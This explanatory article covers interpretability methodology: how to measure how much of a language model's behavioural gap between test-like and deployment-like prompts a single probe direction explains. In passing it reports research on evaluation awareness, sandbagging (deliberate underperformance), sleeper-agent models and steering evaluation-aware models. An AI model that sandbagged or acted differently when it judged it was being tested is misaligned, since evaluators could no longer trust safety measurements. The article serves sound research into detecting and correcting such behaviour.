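# Measuring how much of a model's behavioural difference a single probe direction explains

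## Activations, directions and the two things a direction can explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output, using the numbers it produces between input and output. One of its oldest tools is the probe, a simple formula that turns those internal numbers into a score for some property of the text, such as whether it is true or whether it looks like part of a test. Most probes in current use correspond to a direction in the space of the internal numbers. Researchers who have found such a direction often want to know how much it explains. If a model behaves differently in two conditions and the probe score also differs between them, they may attribute the change in behaviour to whatever the probe detects. However, "how much" has several meanings, and a direction can account for nearly all of the change in one sense and none of it in another.

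A model might answer multiple-choice questions worse when the prompt looks like a test than when it looks like an ordinary user's request, and a probe might detect test-like prompts. A model's representation of, or response to, being tested is usually called evaluation awareness. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real use for all six models studied, but telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. So a probe for test-like prompts could detect something real that has little to do with the gap in performance.

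### Activations and activation differences

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position it holds a vector of d numbers, where d is often several thousand, and every layer adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

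h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention mostly moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. The vector after layer ℓ is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added to it. This running total is the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token position, so a 100-token prompt in an 80-layer model has 8,000 activations. A common choice for probing is the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model produces its answer from there.

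To get the activation difference Δᵢ, we ask the model question i twice, once in a test-like prompt and once in a deployment-like one, and subtract the two activations. Averaging Δᵢ over all the questions gives Δ, which for paired prompts equals the difference between the average activations in the two conditions.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this subtraction to make a direction. They took 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:", and subtracted the last-token activations within each pair. They then averaged the 16 differences and divided the result by its length to get a unit vector. Their sign is reversed, so a high score means deployment. They used this direction to score real user conversations and benchmark questions, which are quite different from those prompts.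 The subtraction that gives Δ uses the conditions in which the behaviour changes, but the one that gives the direction u may use entirely different prompts.

### Reading a direction and intervening on it

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test them on new ones. The weights, rescaled to length 1, form the probe direction u, and u·h is the projection of the activation h onto it. Besides accuracy, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test-like prompt scores above a randomly chosen deployment-like one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

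The mean difference requires no fitting. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which is to collect activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that read as ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. A probe built to separate the classes as well as possible generally has a different direction, because it gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class already vary a lot. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares a range of directions between these two. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

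Steering adds a multiple of u to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αu. If the behaviour changes, the direction can influence it, but this doesn't show that the model's own activations move far enough along u to have that influence. Heidari and colleagues scaled their steering so that a strength of 1 added a vector as long as the average activation, and at some strengths and layers one of their models returned empty responses.

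Projecting out a direction u removes the part of the activation h that lies along u, replacing h with h − (u·h)u. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write the removed part back. An unwanted response mode fell from 21 of 50 completions to 9 in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while projecting out a random direction made almost no difference. Even a null result needs careful interpretation because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

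Whole-state patching needs two prompts and three runs. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the second uses "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the complete activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. The experimenter then checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. In the test example, the experimenter can copy either way between the deployment and test runs, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two are not symmetric. Copying from the deployment run into the test run shows whether that activation is enough to restore the good answers, while the reverse copy shows whether the good answers needed it. Both patches replace the whole activation, so isolating the effect of u requires patching only the part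 along u.

### The behavioural margin

All these interventions need an outcome to measure. Accuracy is a coarse measure because a model can shift a long way towards a wrong answer before its answer changes. A behavioural margin measures this shift. For a multiple-choice question, it can be the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

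Suppose the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.8 in the deployment version and its strongest rival 0.1. The margin is ln(0.8/0.1), about 2.08. In the test version the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, so the margin is about 0.51. The margin has fallen by three quarters, but accuracy is unchanged if the model picks its most likely letter, because the answer changes only when the margin drops below zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference for patching experiments. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

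### Three questions about one direction

With Δ, u and a margin in hand, "how much does the test direction explain?" splits into three questions.

- What share of the average activation difference lies along u? This is the activation share, the fraction of the squared length of Δ that falls on the direction. It is pure geometry and ignores what the model does next.
- What share of the variation between examples lies along u? The differences Δᵢ are not all alike. One question's activation may shift far more than another's, or in another direction, and this share says how much of the scatter around the average falls on u.
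- What share of the change in behaviour does u carry? This is the behavioural share. It depends on how the later layers respond to each part of the activation difference, and neither of the other shares contains that information.

Two made-up models show how freely the answers can vary. Each has an activation of three numbers, and the direction u picks out the first. On deployment-like prompts, all three numbers are zero and the margin is 2. On test-like prompts, the activations shift as follows.

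| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, question 1 | (1, 3, 2) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Activation difference, question 2 | (1, 3, −2) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Average difference Δ | (1, 3, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| How the margin depends on the activation | 2 − 3 × first number | 2 − 3 × second number |
| Margin in the test condition | −1 | −1 |
| Accuracy of the probe along u | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the average difference along u | 10% | 90% |
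| Share of the variation between examples along u | 0% | 100% |
| Share of the change in behaviour carried by u | 100% | 0% |

In both models, a threshold of 0.5 on the first number perfectly separates test-like from deployment-like prompts. In both, the margin falls from 2 to −1 in the test condition, so correct answers become wrong. Setting the first number back to zero in that condition returns model A's margin to 2 but leaves model B's at −1. The probe's accuracy alone can't distinguish the two models, and someone who also looked at the geometry would probably pick the wrong one as the model whose drop the direction explains.

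The reason is that a probe only needs the two groups of examples to lie further apart along u than each group spreads along u, so even a tiny gap is enough if the spread is smaller still. Many directions can meet that condition in a space of thousands of dimensions. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Probes for it reached an AUROC above 99%, even when built from prompts unrelated to the misbehaviour. The probes' makers suggested that triggered and untriggered activations sit so far apart that they stay separate along many directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states that many probes can therefore reach the same accuracy while pointing in different directions, and that accuracy does not show which of them, if any, the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) notes that even a direction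 the network ignores has some small covariance with the target in a finite sample.

Probe accuracy and intervention effects also differ in real networks. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a probe accuracy of 1.000 at every one of 32 layers. The effect of intervening along a vision-language axis was much more local and was largest at layer 5. The single-direction probe was also perfect at that layer, so perfect accuracy is not evidence against a causal effect either.

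In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers about factual statements and defined the margin as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned feature directions, and ranked its features both by alignment with a single truth probe and by how sensitive the margin was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's own score changed most when they removed the probe-only features. When they resampled the data, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank (10.5% against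 5.9%), but the order stayed the same.

A null result can also mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered along a direction that decoded truth with an accuracy of 1.000, at doses of up to 8.6% of the typical activation length. In one model, the rate of truthful answers stayed at 0 in 1,000 at every dose. The rate was already zero without steering, so this result doesn't show that the direction's behavioural share is zero. Steering could have moved the margin considerably without producing a single truthful answer.

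### Why an evaluator needs the behavioural share

Safety evaluators want to know how a model will act in deployment. If the model detects that it is being tested, one remedy is to suppress the internal signal that represents this. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to behave differently in evaluations and found that steering could make it act during evaluation as it would in deployment. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness.

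How far to trust a test run with the direction u projected out depends on how much of the behaviour change u accounts for. Suppose a model scores 90% on deployment-like prompts and 60% on test-like ones, and projecting out u raises the test score to 66%. The direction then accounts for 6 of the 30 points, or a fifth of the gap, and an evaluator who took 66% as the deployment score would be 24 points too low. The evaluator could not detect this error from the probe's accuracy or from a large activation share.

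Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed a fraction of this kind in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their probe for test-like prompts reached an AUROC of 0.816, yet steering with probes recovered less than 5% of the accuracy that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lost when they instructed it to underperform. An instruction caused that loss, so a direction for test-likeness was perhaps never likely to undo it. In most cases, nobody has computed this fraction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 reports test awareness shaping a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gives little or no estimate of which way the behaviour shifts, or how far.

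## Choosing the conditions and fitting the direction

The share of a difference that a probe direction explains depends on the prompts chosen to represent each condition, the examples and formula used to fit the direction, and the layer and token position. With the same model and activations, one defensible set of choices can put 100% of the activation difference along the direction and another less than 10%.

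### What the two conditions differ in

Prompts that look like tests usually differ from ordinary requests in format as well as context. Benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, while users' requests vary in form. A probe fitted to tell the two apart may therefore detect the layout. Devbunova (2026) tested this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* with a 2×2 design that crosses a prompt's context (evaluation or deployment) with its format (benchmark or casual).

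Evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard sets of exam-style questions. Deployment prompts in casual format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. Devbunova created deployment prompts in benchmark format by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Evaluation prompts in casual format were the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

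Devbunova then fitted two kinds of probe to the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe saw only the usual contrast, benchmark questions against casual ShareGPT messages. The paired probe saw all four groups, so format no longer gave away the label. At layer 24, they classified these percentages of prompts as evaluations:

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
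|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first turns | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe sorted the prompts almost entirely by format, and its error on the rewritten messages stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers for which Devbunova gives results. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova sampled the ShareGPT messages to match the length distribution of the benchmark questions. The medians before matching were 113 characters for the messages and 248 for the questions. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the messages as evaluations after they were rewritten in academic prose with their layout unchanged. Some of the benchmark-style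 rewrites accidentally included an answer, but removing those answers raised the error from 55–70% to 94–95%.

The paired probe's 7.2% shows that the activations contain something that separates the two groups when format can't, but it is less clear that this is the context. Every deployment prompt, in either format, started as a ShareGPT message, every evaluation prompt came from some other dataset, and the test prompts were a random fifth of the same pool. A probe that detected ShareGPT's typical subject matter would have done just as well. The first line of a MuTual dialogue, without its question, may also contain little sign of a test, and Devbunova calls it a proxy.

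Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used in safety testing, as an evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues' probes had consistently flagged safety benchmarks, so two directions labelled "evaluation" can classify the same kind of prompt in opposite ways. Models' own classifications also depend on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had open models classify prompts from Devbunova's four groups. The best AUROC was 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary transcripts.

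A little algebra shows what this does to a share. Suppose that context shifts the average activation by a vector c, that format shifts it by f, and that the two shifts add. If a fraction p of the evaluation prompts and a fraction q of the deployment prompts are in benchmark format, the mean difference between the classes is

c + (p − q)f

The usual contrast has p = 1 and q = 0, so the mean difference includes the whole format shift. If c = (0, 1) and f = (4, 0), the mean difference is (4, 1) and the direction is u = (4, 1)/√17. On new prompts of the same two kinds, 100% of the activation difference lies along u, but 16/17 of its squared length, or 94%, comes from format. If we compare evaluation and deployment prompts that are both in benchmark format, the activation difference is (0, 1), and the share along u drops to 1/17, about 6%.

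So someone who called u the evaluation direction and reported 100% would have measured mostly layout. Interventions don't fix this, because if the model answers worse when it handles multiple-choice layouts badly, projecting out u may well restore its performance. The behavioural share along u will then be large and real, but the difference it explains will still be an effect of format.

When its groups are the right size, the paired design makes p equal to q, which removes f from the formula. With a mild imbalance, f contributes again. If 60% of the evaluation prompts and 40% of the deployment prompts are in benchmark format, the mean difference is (0.8, 1), and format accounts for 39% of its squared length. The design can also test the assumption that the shifts add. If they do, the difference between contexts should be about the same vector in benchmark and casual formats.

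Another option is to change only a phrase and keep the layout fixed. Heidari and colleagues did this with prompt pairs that announce either an AI evaluator or a real user, but the resulting direction may track the words "AI evaluator" rather than anything a model would detect in a realistic test.

### Fitting and measuring on different data

Suppose we average the activation difference over 200 questions and use the average itself as the direction, so that u = Δ/|Δ|. The activation share along u is

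(u·Δ)²/|Δ|² = |Δ|²/|Δ|² = 1

The share is 100% for any model and any pair of conditions, even if we shuffle the labels so that the two "conditions" are random halves of the same prompts. The direction has to come from other data for the share to be informative.

Statisticians call this mistake circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data to characterise the variables and then to draw inferences from them. In its example, researchers find that a treatment made no overall change to the firing of a group of neurons, split the neurons by their baseline activity, and find that firing increased in those with low baseline activity. Selecting neurons for a low first measurement makes a higher second one likely, even if the treatment had no effect.

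With activations the effect can be very large, because two averages can differ by chance in so many dimensions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses a measure called d′, the gap between two classes along a direction in units of the spread within a class. It calculates d′ along the mean-difference direction at every layer, using the same activations that built the direction, which saves running the model again. This may be good enough for ranking layers if the inflation is similar at each one, but the value itself is hard to interpret. For two classes of n examples each, drawn from the same noise distribution with equal variance in all d dimensions, d′ on the fitting data is about √(2d/n). With 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, d′ would be about 9 on the fitting data and about zero on new examples.

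How to split the data depends on what the examples have in common. Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, each with several true and false answers. They split it by question, so that no question contributed answers to both fitting and testing. With a random split by answer, a direction that reflected the topics of the fitting questions could have scored better on test answers to the same questions. They also held out two parts of the data. To test whether the best of several directions beat the mean difference, they chose the best direction on the first part and measured its advantage on the second, because the highest of several noisy values tends to be too high.

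If data are scarce, one can fit the direction on half the questions, measure the share on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two shares. Every question is then used for both fitting and measuring, but no direction is measured on the questions used to fit it. The share will usually fall below 100% even if the same direction underlies both halves, because the averages computed from each half contain sampling noise.

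Splitting a dataset doesn't control for a confound present throughout it. The standard probe in the 2×2 study would have had nearly perfect accuracy on a random split, so Devbunova tested it on reformatted prompts instead.

### The best detector and the mean difference

Even with clean conditions and separate data, there is more than one direction to choose from. Along a direction w, the gap between the average scores of two classes is w·Δ. If both classes have the covariance Σ, the variance of the scores inside a class is wᵀΣw. The Fisher discriminant is the direction with the largest gap relative to this spread, so it maximises

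(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

To find it, we can multiply all activations by Σ^(−1/2), which rescales the space so that each class spreads equally in every direction. The spread then no longer matters for the choice, and the best direction is simply the rescaled mean difference, Σ^(−1/2)Δ. Scoring a rescaled activation Σ^(−1/2)h with this vector gives Δᵀ Σ^(−1) h. In terms of the original activations, the best direction is therefore

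w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

If the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score achieves a higher AUROC.

Take two numbers, with Δ = (3, 1) and Σ = diag(9, 1). The first number differs more between the classes, but it also varies more inside each class, with a standard deviation of 3 against 1. Measured in standard deviations, the two numbers separate the classes equally well. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (3/9, 1/1) = (1/3, 1), so it gives three times as much weight to the number that moved less. Its cosine with the mean difference is

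(3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √(10/9)) = 2 / (10/3) = 0.6

The activation share is the square of this, 36%. But the average activation difference is a single vector, (3, 1), and the direction along that vector contains all of it. The remaining 64% is left out because the best detector was used as if it were the direction of change, so it isn't evidence of a second feature.

The gap can be much wider than in the example. If the largest variance in Σ is r times the smallest, the cosine between Δ and Σ⁻¹Δ can be as low as 2√r/(1 + r). The example has r = 9 and reaches this minimum. With r = 100, the cosine can fall to about 0.2, which makes the share about 4%.

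Neuroscientists had the same problem interpreting the weights of classifiers fitted to brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in them. Suppose one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal never reaches the second sensor. A brain-computer interface needs the filter to recover the signal. A surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern, because it shows which sensors the signal reaches.

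Another of their examples has two classes whose averages differ only in the first channel. Noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its scores correlate with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. The squared cosine between its weights, (1, 2), and the difference in class averages is 20%.

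Haufe and colleagues also prove that the pattern for a single filter w is proportional to Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of the data with both classes pooled. For the Fisher discriminant, this gives a vector along the mean difference. In the worked example, multiplying (1/3, 1) by the within-class covariance diag(9, 1) gives (3, 1), and the extra variance between the classes changes only the length. The filter and pattern point the same way when Σ stretches Δ without turning it, for instance when all the numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that the channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

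An activation share should therefore use the pattern. Anyone with a published probe and activations from the same model can convert the probe to a pattern. This conversion won't remove a confound, so if the probe's score tracks layout, its pattern will too.

Standardising the data can lead to a related mistake. Many pipelines, including Devbunova's, divide each number in the activation by its standard deviation before fitting the probe. In the worked example, the standardised mean difference and the best probe are both (1, 1). To turn the probe's weights back into a direction for the original activations, we must divide by the standard deviations again, which gives (1/3, 1). Someone who forgets this step and compares (1, 1) with (3, 1) will report a share of 80%.

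Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters with patterns in image classifiers, where they could create the true direction by altering the images. They stamped text onto photographs of skin lesions or brightened X-rays of hands, and recorded how this alone changed the activations. They compared these changes with directions fitted to images with and without the alteration. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the mean difference was closer to the true change, while the weights of a linear classifier separated the images better. The same geometry applies to language models, although it is harder there to add a feature without changing anything else.

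### Between the two directions

In a real model Σ has thousands of rows and columns, and researchers usually have fewer examples than that, so Σ has no inverse. The usual remedy adds a constant λ to its diagonal:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

A small λ gives a direction close to the best detector, and as λ grows the direction turns towards the mean difference. For the worked example, with normally distributed classes:

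| λ | Unit direction | Activation share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.32, 0.95) | 36% | 0.84 |
| 1 | (0.51, 0.86) | 58% | 0.83 |
| 5 | (0.79, 0.61) | 89% | 0.81 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (0.95, 0.32) | 100% | 0.78 |

A setting that most papers mention only in an appendix, if at all, can nearly triple the activation share while the AUROC barely changes.

Sadeghi and Becker used this family to ask where detection and steering work best. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For each model and concept, they calculated 13 directions from the family plus the mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

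A steering direction could look strong merely because it disrupts the model more, so they compared directions at the same level of side effects. For every direction, they measured how much steering changed the model's next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then recorded the effect on truthfulness or sentiment at the steering strength where this divergence reached a set value, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept.

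Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest much nearer the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the margin between true and false answers only 21–64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe initially steered about as well as the mean difference, but the reviews used for the probe were longer than those in the steering prompts. When both used the same text, the direction at λ = τ steered only 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference.

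The figure of 59 out of 60 comes from repeating this at ten depths in each model. For each combination of depth, model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker found all directions within one standard error of the best for detection, and did the same for steering. They then checked whether the steering range lay further towards the mean difference than the detection range did. It did in 59 cases, though the two ranges partly overlapped in four of them. In the remaining case, truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, the mean difference didn't steer at all.

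Directions at the detection end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so their activation shares were 6% to 21%, lower than the 36% in the worked example. The low cosines also explain much of the weak steering. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only the part of the push along the mean difference matters. Their predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or more in all six combinations of model and concept.

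The mean difference isn't an ideal choice either. In Gemma it barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.596), but steering along it worked. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers. An activation share along Gemma's mean difference would count that component in full.

### Layer and token position

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. Sadeghi and Becker found that, from three eighths of the way through the network onwards, the AUROC of the best probe varied by no more than 0.04 between layers for any model and concept, while the effect of steering varied far more. In LLaMA, steering with the mean difference for truthfulness moved the answer margin by 0.455 nats at layer 10 and by 0.011 at layer 28, although the best probe's AUROC was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. The two steering effects are not exactly comparable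 because the permitted side effect differed between layers, but that difference is unlikely to explain a fortyfold drop. Steering may do little at a late layer because few layers remain to act on the information, even if the layer still holds it.

Sadeghi and Becker fixed their main layer in advance at about 0.44 of the depth, close to the median of 0.46 that Nayan and colleagues found for the best evaluation-awareness probes in 35 models. Fixing the layer in advance also avoids another form of double dipping. Someone who calculates a share at all 32 layers and reports the highest has selected partly for luck. They should choose the layer on one part of the data and report the share from another.

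Token position also matters. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted a direction at the last token but scored each text by its highest-scoring token, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. When they averaged the activations over the text and refitted the direction, the AUROC changed less, by between −0.016 and +0.015. A direction that separates the classes at the end of a prompt may therefore represent something else in the middle. It is safest to fit u and measure Δ at the same layer and position, and to treat a share computed at the last token and one computed from the average over a whole answer as different quantities.

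### Directions from another dataset

The strictest test of a direction uses prompts from a different source, and probes often do badly on it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets, and 0.606 on a dataset in which the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms.

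A low score like the last one could mean that the model represents the two kinds of deception differently. To check, Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the new datasets using only the 100 principal components along which the role-playing activations varied most. These probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The components therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in the new datasets, but the original probe had weighted them in a way that suited only the role-playing data.

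They then searched for a better subset. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved detection on the new dataset, while still fitting the probe's weights on the role-playing data alone. With 8 to 15 components on average, the probe performed nearly as well as one trained directly on the new data. The search used labels from the new datasets, so it shows what is possible rather than how well a probe would do on unfamiliar data.

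Two simpler rules failed to find these components. Taking the same number of highest-variance components worked only on the easiest dataset. Taking the components the original probe weighted most heavily did about as well as the probe itself. Using a language model to read examples from each component and judge which contrasts would generalise did better, closing 78% of the gap to the search on one insider-trading set and 25% on sandbagging.

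This matters whenever a share is calculated using a direction fitted on other data. If only a small part of a new activation difference lies along u, the feature may play a small role in the new conditions, or u may largely reflect peculiarities of the data used to fit it. Fitting a second direction on separate examples from the new conditions helps to distinguish these explanations. If the second direction accounts for a much larger share, the first share was low because of the data used to fit u. Even then, it isn't clear that the model uses the components that transfer, because Yoo and Skapars didn't remove them while the model was running.

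## Computing the share of the average difference

For a direction u fitted on separate data, the activation share of the average difference Δ is

share along u = (u·Δ)² / ‖Δ‖²

Because u has length 1, this is the squared cosine of the angle between u and Δ. For a k-dimensional subspace, we take k perpendicular unit vectors that span it, make them the columns of a matrix P, and compute

share inside the subspace = ‖PᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

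Both shares lie between 0 and 1 and stay the same if we multiply all activations by a constant. Raw squared lengths change with the scale of the activations, which can differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a squared length of 100 would be large in LLaMA and negligible in Gemma.

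### Why the lengths are squared

If Δ = (3, 4), its length is 5. The first dimension has a share of 9/25, or 36%, and the second has 16/25, or 64%. These add up to 100% because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Unsquared lengths would give 3/5 and 4/5, or 60% and 80%, which add up to 140%.

Some papers report lengths, which look quite different once squared. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made steering directions for eight personality tendencies, such as exploring possibilities. Each direction was the mean difference between ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring role-played characters. They made joint directions for twelve pairs of tendencies in the same way, ranking characters by the sum of their two scores. They then tried to rebuild each joint direction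 as a weighted sum of the two single ones.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the residual, which is the part of the joint direction that the two single directions couldn't rebuild, had an average length of 0.38, compared with 1 for the joint direction. The unexplained share is the average of the twelve squared residual lengths, which is 16% rather than 38%. The two single directions therefore account for about 84% of the squared length on average, ranging from 58% for the worst pair to 94% for the best. These shares may be somewhat too high, because a character with a high score on one tendency can also have a high combined score, and its quirks then enter both the single and the joint direction.

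### Several directions that overlap

Researchers often have more than one candidate direction, such as one for evaluation and another for prompt format. These are rarely perpendicular, so their separate shares usually can't be added to get their joint share. With Δ = (3, 4) again, let u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (1, 1)/√2. Measured separately, their shares are 36% and 98%, which add up to 134%. Their joint share is 100%, because together they span the whole plane.

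To make the shares add up, we can remove one direction from Δ, then measure how much of the remainder the other accounts for. If we remove u₁ first, (0, 4) remains. The part of u₂ perpendicular to u₁ points along (0, 1), so we attribute the whole remainder to u₂. If we remove u₂ first, little remains for u₁ to account for.

| Method | Share of u₁ | Share of u₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 36% | 98% | 134% |
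| u₁ first | 36% | 64% | 100% |
| u₂ first | 2% | 98% | 100% |

So u₁ accounts for either 36% or 2% of the same difference, depending on the order, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer one order. The joint share is the same in either order. To calculate it, we convert the directions to perpendicular unit vectors, for instance with a QR decomposition, and use the subspace formula.

A direction can also add more to the joint share than it accounts for alone. If Δ = (0, 1), then u₁ has a share of 0% and u₂ a share of 50%, but the two together account for all of Δ. Discarding u₁ because its own share is zero would halve the joint share. It is therefore best to report the joint share, each direction's share alone, and how much each direction adds when it is included last. Averaging what each direction adds over all orders gives one figure per direction, and these figures sum to the joint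 share (19% and 81% in the table's example). However, this is a convention for dividing the overlap and doesn't establish which direction the overlap belongs to.

Published decompositions often extract components in a fixed order. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) splits each activation into four perpendicular components. The first lies along the output vector of the token the model is about to predict, the third comes from a principal component analysis of what the first two leave, and the fourth is the remainder. The components' squared lengths add up exactly to the activation's squared length, but any overlap between the predicted-token direction and a later component counts towards the predicted token.

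Shares can also add up if some are allowed to be negative. Li, Yue and Gao (2026), in *SelectTTRL*, scored a model's answers to maths problems by their cosine with a direction for correctness. They then compared the five highest-scoring problems with the five lowest-scoring ones and split the gap in scores among three parts of the activation. The features of a sparse autoencoder accounted for 47.6% of the gap, the autoencoder's reconstruction error for 57.2%, and a constant term for −4.8%, because the constant term was slightly larger for the low-scoring problems. These are shares of a projection onto one direction, not of the squared length of the activation difference.

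### What a random direction would score

A random direction in a d-dimensional space has an average share of 1/d, because the squared components of a unit vector add up to 1 and, if all directions are equally likely, each squared component has the same average. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, this average is about 0.02%, so a share of 1% would be very high for a random direction. A random k-dimensional subspace has an average share of k/d.

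Individual draws vary a lot around this average. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) derives the same k/d average for a more general measure and shows that chance values vary more when the measured quantity is concentrated in fewer directions. A single vector Δ is the most concentrated case, so the standard deviation of a random direction's share is about 1.4 times its average, and one random direction in twenty has a share above 0.09%. Relative to the average, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the subspace grows.

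A fraction computed from unsquared lengths needs a different baseline. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which measures projections of changes in a network's weights, uses a random baseline of √(k/d) for k directions in d dimensions. For one direction in 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or 1.6%. Comparing a fraction of 1.6% with the squared-length baseline of 0.02% would make a chance-level result look 64 times larger than chance.

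The more serious problem is that activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that on three of seven tasks, a truth direction accounted for 1% or less of the variance in activations, while a single perpendicular direction, chosen for its high variance, accounted for 28% to 36%. If Δ has a large component along such a direction, almost any direction fitted to that model's activations may overlap with Δ.

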